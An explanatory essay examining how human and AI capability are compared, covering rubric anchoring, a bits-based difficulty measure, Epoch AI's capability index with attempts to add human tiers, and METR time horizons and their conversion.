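Using a rubric in place of an anchor is a more disciplined form of "virtual equating", in which a judge decides which items resemble each other. The rubric's written levels make these judgments more consistent, but the levels still have to capture everything that makes a question hard, and do so equally well for people and machines.

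If each side answers 100 questions with the same ratings, and the ratings miss random differences in difficulty of about 1 logit, those differences give the comparison a standard error of only 0.14 logits. The way questions are selected can cause a much larger error. Benchmark developers often discard questions that current models answer correctly, and a question that passed this filter can have the same ratings as one from an ordinary school exam. If the machines' questions were filtered this way, they would be harder for machines than the ratings imply, and adding more questions would not reduce the error.

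Researchers could check this directly by giving the same rated questions to people and models. They would plot each group's share of right answers against the level of demand, then compare the groups on questions with identical ratings. If the ratings work as an anchor, the gap between people and machines should be about the same on all of these questions, apart from chance. If machines lead on some and trail on others, the rubrics are missing something that affects difficulty.

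Two 2026 studies of medical exams use part of this design, because the difficulty of such exams' questions has already been estimated from real candidates. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult* (2026), 12 language models rate how hard each question would be for its intended candidates, with and without a rubric. Seven of them also compare pairs of questions in both orders, to test whether order affects the judgment. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tests whether models' ratings or their own answers better predict difficulty, and whether combining the two improves the prediction. Such studies can show whether a rating predicts difficulty for people. To link people and machines, a rating must also predict difficulty for machines, and be equally accurate for both.

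### Difficulty in bits

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) defines difficulty mathematically. His C-test consists of sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A question is easy if a short description of the rule produces the continuation quickly.

The definition adapts a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who combined the length of a program with the logarithm of its running time. In the C-test, the program is a prompt in ordinary language and a fixed language model, the reference machine, runs it:

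difficulty = smallest value of [cost of the prompt + log₂(tokens processed)]

The difficulty is the lowest total, in bits, among all prompts that yield the right continuation. The first part of a prompt's total is −log₂ of the probability that the reference machine assigns to it after the visible part of the sequence, so common phrases add few bits. The second part is log₂ of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it takes to run the prompt. For example, a prompt with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits, and running it for 1,024 tokens adds 10. If no other prompt has a lower total, the difficulty is about 30 bits. Each further bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the rule.

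The sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c has two. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c, but if every letter after the first appears twice, it is d. The two rules are about equally simple. Showing more of a sequence eventually eliminates such competing rules.

Developers can create and check questions that no person or model can yet solve, because the answer comes from the rule. Across twelve language models, a question's difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance. The models' abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

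The reference machine replaces the anchor. Its probabilities determine how many bits each prompt takes, so another reference machine would give different difficulties. The theory guarantees only that these differences stay below some constant. That constant can be large, and the differences may vary from question to question. The published difficulties are also upper limits, because the search may not find the prompt that takes the fewest bits.

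Hernández-Orallo relies on language models to represent human culture. A prompt such as "the kings and queens of England" takes few bits because the phrase is common, and almost any good language model can then recite the list, but many people cannot. Sequences that depend on memorised lists may therefore be much harder for people than their bits suggest, while those that depend on applying a rule to letters may not be. The correlation of −0.79 does not show whether this is so, because the twelve test-takers and the reference machine were all language models.

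Researchers could test this by giving people a few hundred of the easier sequences, half based on recall and half on rules, with the same range of difficulty in bits. If people's success rate falls along the same curve for both kinds as difficulty rises, their ability in bits would be comparable with a model's. If people have a separate curve for each kind but models have one curve for both, a person would have two abilities in bits, and whether a model was ahead could depend on which one the researchers used.

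## Placing people on Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Hernández-Orallo used to check his measure of difficulty, combines a language model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The index covers only AI models, so it has no official human score to compare with the 174. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried twice to add people, in March and September 2026. When the lab first included every benchmark, average people scored higher than experts with PhDs.

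### How the index joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical model behind the index:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Here it predicts an AI model's score on a whole benchmark rather than the chance of answering one question correctly. The slope corresponds to a question's discrimination.

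Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The anchors are models tested on several benchmarks. Suppose all slopes are 1 and model X scores 73% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B. X is then one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A. If model Y was tested only on B and scored 50%, it is one unit more capable than X, and we would expect it to score 88% on A.

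This is a link through common test-takers, and it assumes that X is equally capable on both benchmarks, which is only roughly true even among AI models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken. Such errors partly cancel out because many models connect the benchmarks. The average model has about seven scores, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer.

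The estimated trend in AI capability hardly depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. When they refitted their statistical model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is less certain. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve and provide little evidence of where its middle is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. An AI model's scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of this error on its rating, but a group of people whose only score is a good one on a new benchmark would be rated too highly.

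### Why 130 and 150 are not human levels

As in any two-parameter model, the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, a set of common-sense language puzzles called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing a different benchmark made little difference to the estimates.

The published index uses other conventions. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describe a change that Epoch AI made in November 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty. In the current method, Epoch AI makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one. It then converts each capability C to an index value:

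index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Epoch's capability index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither score has a margin of error. The margins for other models describe their positions relative to these two. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the fixed versions are the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at medium effort. The October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.59.

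Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because both try to measure a broad ability. But an IQ of 100 is the average of a human population, while 100 on the index is not the average of anything. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and absolute values "meaningless by themselves". The index can still be used to compare gaps between models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by 24 points, somewhat more than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These gaps would be the same whether the average person belonged at 90 or at 190, so they don't show where to place people on the index.

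According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch AI's capability index can combine many different benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside quantity, but this also makes the result harder to interpret.

Even an index built on comparisons with people may not place those people on its scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, adapts Epoch AI's method and uses how far each AI agent beats or trails a human reference solution. It sets one agent, Kimi K2.7, to 0 and gives the human reference no score, "since its code cannot beat itself". A single human score would also be hard to define, because an agent might need a strength of 5 to match the human solution on one task and 40 on another.

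### How average people came out above experts

For its March 2026 analysis, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* entered groups of people into the data of Ho and colleagues as if each group were another AI model. It collected published human scores and sorted them into four tiers:

- Average Human: online crowd workers and other people without special training
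- Skilled Generalist: people with advanced education in a different field
- Domain Expert: specialists with PhDs or experienced professionals
- Top Performer: elite performers, such as the best player of a game

It also added committees of people from some tiers.

This method does have an anchor, since people and AI models took some of the same benchmarks. Suppose a tier has a score on only one benchmark. Its fitted capability is then the benchmark's difficulty plus a term for how well the tier did:

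capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

This correctly puts the tier above the models it beat on that benchmark and below those that beat it. But if two tiers took different benchmarks, comparing them depends on how much harder one benchmark is than the other, which is estimated almost entirely from the AI models' scores.

An invented example shows how the index can place experts below average people. AI models find a set of puzzles harder than a science exam, so the puzzles have a difficulty of 3 and the exam has a difficulty of 2. Both tests have a slope of 1. Experts would beat average people on both tests, but each group has taken only one of them.

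| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science exam | Capability from the known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 27% | 50% | 2 |
| Average people | 88% | not tested (would score 27%) | 5 |
| Experts | not tested (would score 95%) | 73% | 3 |

Average people appear two units more capable than experts. Their 88% on the puzzles places them high because AI models do badly on those puzzles, even though nearly everyone would find the puzzles easy. The experts' exam result places them lower, even though most people would fail that exam. If both groups had taken both tests, a least-squares fit with the same difficulties would put average people at about 3.1 and experts at about 4.8.

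The real data had the same gaps. Average people scored 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, 83.7% on the trick questions in SimpleBench, and 100% on a visual physics test that three volunteers took. The experts' scores came from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, which test academic knowledge. With every benchmark included, the Average Human tier ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts.

Epoch AI's current figures show roughly how large the effect is. Epoch lists ARC-AGI with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By the formula above, the average crowd worker's 77% corresponds to an index value of 151, just above GPT-5, and the 98% for a panel of ordinary people corresponds to 164. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 25%, while teams of mathematics undergraduates and specialists together solved 35%. Based on the scores of GPT-5 and the earlier model o1,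 35% corresponds to an estimated index value of about 154. A panel of ordinary people solving puzzles would therefore rank about 10 points above the mathematics teams.

The Policy Lab tested whether missing scores had caused the reversal. Wherever average people had scored over 90% on a benchmark, it gave Skilled Generalists and experts an assumed score of 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people. The average tier still looked too capable, which the lab attributes to a lack of scores for average people on hard benchmarks. Assumed scores can't show where any tier belongs on the index, but the result supports the idea that missing scores caused the reversal.

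### What removing eight benchmarks does

For its main results, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because their developers had designed them to be easy for people: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, WinoGrande and the visual physics test. It also added PRBench Finance, a benchmark of professional finance tasks. The tiers then came out in the expected order.

| Tier | Human scores | Capability |
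|---|---|---|
| Average Human | ScienceQA 88.4%, MMLU 34.5% | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | GSM8K 96.8%, OSWorld 72.4%, MATH 40%, GPQA Diamond 21.9% | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | MMLU 89.8%, GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7% | 2.54 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | PRBench Finance 79.6%, FrontierMath 35% | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | 4.53 |

The lab's baselines for this analysis also include a TriviaQA score of 79.7% for average people, although TriviaQA is one of the benchmarks it removed. On the same scale, Claude 3 Opus was just above the Skilled Generalists, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the Domain Experts, and GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

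The lab says that its results apply only to technical and scientific questions, and removing the benchmarks is reasonable for a claim limited to those. But it makes the comparison less favourable to people, because the lab removed tests that suit people and kept some that suit AI models, such as GPQA Diamond, whose developers selected questions that most non-experts got wrong. In the five-question test invented earlier, people and the AI system were tied, but dropping the two questions that suited people would put the system ahead by about 1.3 logits.

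Getting the tiers in the expected order is also weak evidence that the scale works. The lab knew which order was plausible, saw that the full data contradicted it, and then reported an analysis that produced it. Because the lab chose that analysis partly for its order, the order can't independently confirm the scale. The lab did explain its reasons and publish both analyses, so readers can judge the choice.

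These values are based on very few human scores. The table fills only 12 of the 155 possible combinations of five tiers and 31 benchmarks. None of the human tiers would meet Epoch AI's current requirement for including an AI model, which is at least four scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing.

Some of the scores also measure something other than what their tier suggests:

- The Skilled Generalists' 40% on MATH comes from one computer science PhD student, and the Top Performers' 90% comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
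- Both people took MATH questions from all five difficulty levels, but the lab entered their scores for the hardest level, where they would probably have done worse.
- The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other. Nobody took the test to produce it.
- The 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's developers.

The value for Domain Experts is the most believable, but it adds little to the direct comparison on GPQA Diamond. The lab estimates that AI models passed this tier in May 2025, one month after OpenAI's o3 passed the higher of the two expert baselines on GPQA Diamond.

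### The first crossing dates

The lab dated each crossing by drawing a straight line through the capabilities of the leading AI models and finding where it met each human tier.

| Tier | Estimated crossing |
|---|---|
| Average Human | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | May 2025 |
| Top Performer | October 2027 (95% interval May 2027 to March 2028) |

These dates imply progress of about 0.82 units a year. The lab notes that the interval for the last date covers uncertainty about the AI trend but not about the human tier. At this pace, an error of 0.34 units in the Top Performer value would move the date by five months, which is as far as the interval extends on either side.

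The errors could easily be larger. Suppose the gold medallist, who scored 90% across all levels of MATH, would have scored 80% on the hardest level. With a slope of 1, using 80% instead would lower the capability estimated from this score by 0.81 units, or about a year of AI progress. The other score in the tier comes from a game of locating photos, and AI models often do better or worse on the corresponding benchmark, GeoBench, than their overall capability predicts.

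The AI half of the forecast seems to have held up so far. In the original data, 20 points on the published index correspond to about 0.84 units, so Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is about one unit. That would put Claude Fable 5.2 near 3.8 on the lab's scale, between the committee of experts and the Top Performers. The lab's trend line also reaches 3.8 in November 2026. The conversion is rough because the two analyses used different benchmarks, and it doesn't test whether 4.53 is the right level for the best people.

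The positions also depend on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the AI scores about as well. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, a score of 90% lies 2.2 units above a score of 50%, and a score of 98% lies 3.9 units above it. On a straight line that is equally steep at the midpoint, those distances are 1.6 and 1.9 units. The choice of curve affects human tiers more than most AI models because many human baselines are close to the maximum and a tier has few other scores to balance them.

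One reader objected that in some sense the claims clearly could not be true, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The reader thought the tier names obscured the analysis's real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and said other studies had already made this obvious.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that a model that matches experts on a benchmark can't necessarily replace them at work, where tasks are ambiguous and take repeated effort. It defended the narrower claim by saying that real experts took these benchmarks in limited time and did worse than the leading models. This is a good defence of the GPQA Diamond result, but it does not apply to the position of a whole tier, which includes people who never took most of the benchmarks, or to scores that are only estimates or rates of agreement.

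### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the lab published a new analysis that gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each skill. It also has a difficulty d and a floor g, the score expected from guessing:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

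- Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of specialised biology and chemistry
- Agentic Capabilities: long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests

This removes the direct cause of the reversal. In the invented example, average people would get a high estimate for puzzle ability, but this would no longer raise their estimate for science. The experts' puzzle ability would be unknown, because they took no puzzle tests. With four abilities to estimate per test-taker instead of one, many more would be unknown for the same reason.

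The new table covers more benchmarks, but only 6% of its cells contain a score. Its nine human tiers, including two for high school students, have about 50 scores in total. Domain Experts have 13 scores, but five of these come from overlapping parts of GPQA. Committees of Skilled Generalists have one score, and Top Performers have two.

With so few scores, repeated runs of the analysis found two different sets of skills. The lab therefore added two assumptions. It required some human tiers to be at least as good as others on every skill. For example, Domain Experts had to be at least as good as Skilled Generalists, and committees at least as good as their members. It also nudged the analysis toward rating each new release in a family of AI models above the one before, unless the scores showed otherwise.

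The ordering of people is plausible, since an expert outside their own field is much like a skilled generalist and there is little reason to expect them to be worse. But the data provide little evidence for or against it. The lab measured how well each version of the analysis predicted scores that it had left out, where higher is better. Adding only the human ordering to the version with four skills and neither assumption barely changed the result, from 7,583.9 to 7,583.3. Adding the assumption about AI families as well raised it to 7,710.4.

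The lab says its ordering implies nothing about the size of the gaps between tiers. But in a Bayesian analysis, an imposed order can create a gap by itself. Suppose two tiers have no scores on a skill, and the prior for each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Requiring the second tier to be at least as good as the first puts them 1.13 units apart on average, even if they are actually equally able. The lab's priors may produce a different number, but gaps like this affect the crossing dates.

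### Six runs against four

With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills but placed people differently. The best AI models ranked above the average person on Fluid Intelligence in six runs and below in the other four. The lab reports that both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, and it bases its main results on the six.

This does not mean there is a 60% chance that AI models are ahead. Each run explores possible values from its own starting point and can get stuck near one solution. The number of runs that end at each solution depends partly on where they started, so it is a poor guide to that solution's probability.

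The disagreement is largest for Agentic Capabilities, where the four runs put the human tiers 2.71 units lower on average than the six did. The four runs put people 0.71 units higher on Fluid Intelligence, and the difference on Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning was 0.04. The lab normally used an AI model in its forecasts only if the standard deviation of the model's ability on that skill was below 0.33. People have only a handful of scores that depend on agentic skill, so the large shift there resembles the free constant between two separate groups of test-takers.

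For abstract puzzles, the direct scores are more informative than the index. The average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 91.25%. These scores show that AI systems can now beat the average person on one of the benchmarks that define the skill, which a comparison of six runs against four would not show. The competition entry may be specialised for the puzzles, so its score does not show that general-purpose models have more fluid intelligence than people.

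### Which parts of the new forecasts come from data

The lab based its forecasts on the record-setting AI models for each skill and assumed that progress would continue at the rate of the previous year and a half. The table shows the main results from the six runs and the human scores on the benchmarks that the lab says define each skill.

| Skill | Estimated crossing | Relevant human scores |
|---|---|---|
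| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | All tiers already passed | Several for Domain Experts and Skilled Generalists, one for a committee of experts |
| Fluid Intelligence | Domain Experts in spring 2027, Top Performers in mid-2028 | None for either tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | Skilled Generalists in about August 2026, committees of experts by mid-2027 | None for either tier |

The science result has the most support. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and the experts 81.2%. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the best model scored 80.9% in chemistry, where experts scored 43.3%, and 87.5% in biology, where experts scored 60.5%. The lab gives probabilities of 85% to 95% that AI models have passed each tier. It also notes that every model since 2023 is above the human baselines on this skill, and attributes this to the models' broad recall rather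 than to an ability to do science.

The dates for Fluid Intelligence depend much more on assumptions. No Domain Expert or Top Performer took ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or the visual physics test. The Skilled Generalist score of 98% on ARC-AGI comes from science and engineering graduates, and the ordering requires Domain Experts to be at least as good. The estimate of how much better they are comes from the priors and from their scores on other benchmarks. The forecast that AI will pass experts in spring 2027 therefore projects a measured AI trend towards an expert level that nobody has measured directly.

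The closest human score for agentic tasks is 72.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, achieved by college students who did not know the software. AI models soon pass every human tier on this skill in the four other runs, but in the six runs they don't reach the level of expert committees until mid-2027.

The lab's 95% intervals are much wider than its headline dates suggest. In the six runs, they all end by 2035. In the other four, the interval for Fluid Intelligence stays fairly narrow, but the others are very wide. Neither set of intervals accounts for the possibility that the other group of runs is right.

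The lab made no forecast for Legacy QA. People appear to lead there, but only over older models, because nobody had run the tests that best define this skill on models newer than mid-2024. Most of those older models already scored around 90%.

The dates for Top Performers in the two analyses, October 2027 and mid-2028, refer to different groups of people. In March, the Olympiad gold medallist's 90% on MATH counted as a Top Performer score. In September, the lab moved it to Domain Experts and moved the 89.8% on MMLU from Domain Experts to the best high school students. The September Top Performers are the best GeoBench player and the highest-scoring person on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning tasks.

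More human data could replace many of these assumptions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab asks for scores from experts on easy and medium benchmarks, and from average people on hard ones. A few dozen people from each tier, answering random samples of questions from two or three benchmarks per skill, would be enough to show how far apart the tiers are on each skill without imposing an order. Current AI models should answer the same questions, because a gap between two human tiers does not show where the models belong.

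## Measuring AI by the time tasks take people

Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, but METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the time tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

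### From success rates to a horizon

METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and an automatic check usually decides whether it succeeded. If a task takes people t minutes, the model's chance p of success follows a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This resembles the Rasch curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR estimates α and β for each model. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so

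horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose α is 4.26 and β is 0.6. The horizon is then 2 to the power 7.1, or 137 minutes, the same as GPT-5's. The model would complete 87% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 28 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

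Horizons are expressed in the time people take to do tasks, but the formula uses these times only to measure how long each task is and doesn't include how often people succeed. If people failed twice as often while those who succeeded took the same time, no horizon would change. Every horizon would halve if people worked twice as fast, even though the models were no worse. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is as good as a person who has two hours.

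### How METR got the human times

METR hired professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that tasks typically had about four human attempts each.

METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, ignoring failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, while the other two give up after 10. The task counts as a 4-hour task, although half the people could not do it in 10 hours. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

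*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to see how much these choices matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. But the errors would not cancel if the people METR hired were all unusually fast or slow. A bias as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

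METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long professionals would take in their own jobs, because the people it hired did not know the project. It compares them to new hires or freelancers. Ignoring failures makes the times too short, and nobody has measured whether the two biases cancel out.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

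### Giving people a horizon

An analyst could put people on METR's scale by fitting the same curve to their attempts, including the failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that human reliability also tends to fall as tasks get longer, so requiring a model to succeed on half the tasks of every length could set a standard that people do not meet either.

Suppose people complete 90% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of 8-hour tasks, so their horizon is 8 hours. The model in the example above, with a horizon of 137 minutes, succeeds on half the tasks of that length, while people succeed on 69%. The model does better than people only on tasks shorter than about four and a half minutes, where the two curves cross.

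A human-relative horizon defined by the crossing point is very unstable. If people completed only 37% of the 8-hour tasks instead of 50%, the crossing would move to about 25 seconds, and the model would appear to have fallen further behind even though people had done worse. This is because the two curves would be almost parallel, so a small change in the slope of either would move the crossing a long way.

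Real data produce equally strange results. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a crossing point at about 840,000 years. The same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Under that assumption, the estimated date at which models reach human level changes much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

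Comparing success rates at each task length is more informative. A model with a higher rate at every length outperforms the people METR hired on these tasks. If its rate is higher only on short tasks, people still have an advantage on longer ones. But the human rates partly measure patience. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, people received extra pay for speed or success, and they failed by giving up. Someone who gave up on an eight-hour task after three may have been able to finish it.

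### Up to 27 hours

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite that still had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. Adding tasks lowered the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. The task suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. In May, METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

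METR's update in November used new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people tested. This is better evidence about human-level performance than the 27-hour figure because both sides attempted the same tasks, so the comparison needs no conversion into hours. The result applies only to those people and those kinds of task.

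Models did less well on some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automatic check can't decide whether an evaluation is useful, so skilled people have to spend time judging each one.

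Timing people on longer tasks is expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Two attempts would also give only a rough estimate of how long each task takes. If people's times vary by a factor of 2.3 (one standard deviation), the average of two has a standard error of a factor of 1.8, even if both attempts succeed.

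### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tests this assumption by fitting a curve that lets that amount vary. With data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, this curve predicted held-out results better than one that keeps it fixed.

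Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line.

The same analysis estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of how models have improved even where the times it gives are wrong. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* warns that there is no reason to expect the line to stay straight for longer tasks, which matters for any method that extends the scale beyond tasks people have been timed on.

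### Converting Epoch's index into hours

One such method starts from a model's general benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues, whose statistical model is behind Epoch AI's index, took AI models that had both an estimated capability C and a METR horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, so capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A fit using GPQA Diamond scores alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For GPT-5 at high effort, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes, about a third more than METR's 137.

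Small errors in capability cause large errors in the time horizon, because the horizon doubles with each increase of 0.19 units. An error of 0.1 changes it by 45%. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5, so the projection appears to use 168-hour weeks. Someone working 40 hours a week would need well over a year to work 17 weeks of that length.

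The longest horizons in the original fit were a few hours, so newer models provide a rough test of the formula outside its range. Claude Fable 5.2 is about one unit of capability above GPT-5, so the formula would give it a horizon of about 125 hours. The longest horizon that METR reported for any public model in November was 27 hours. The 125 hours is an extrapolation rather than a measurement, and the gap doesn't show where the error lies, because METR's tasks and Epoch AI's index have both changed since the fit.

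*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the index with horizons derived from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the estimate from Google's, so the two estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes.

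Much of this gap could come from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored automatically. Both kinds of horizon could be right for their own tasks, but the gap is too large for a converted horizon to represent hours of ordinary work at an AI company.

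The formula also can't be used to estimate time horizons for people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's first analysis put domain experts at 2.54 on roughly the same capability scale, which the formula converts to a horizon of two hours. Average people, at 0.55, would get about five seconds. Yet METR's human times include tasks that took skilled people up to eight hours, and most adults can do tasks much longer than five seconds. The formula describes how benchmark scores relate to the length of tasks AI models can complete, and this relationship is evidently different for people.

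### Predicting human times from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work with single tasks instead of whole models. They collected results on METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks, and used the two-parameter IRT model to estimate each task's difficulty b from which AI systems completed it. They then used METR's human times to fit a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

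Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute task should take people nearly two hours. Liu and colleagues can use this relationship to predict a human time for any task that enough AI systems have attempted, even if nobody has timed a person on it.

The line had an R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks, which is a strong relationship, but the tasks range from a few seconds to eight hours, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to get. If one standard deviation of the human times is a factor of 10, the typical error for a single task is still a factor of 2.7.

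The closest check on other tasks used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges. The predictions had an R² of only 0.45, but 92.3% of them were between half and twice the recorded human time. If both figures refer to logarithms of time and the errors follow a bell curve, the recorded times must have been fairly similar. Guessing the same middling time for every task would then have been within a factor of two for about 81% of tasks.

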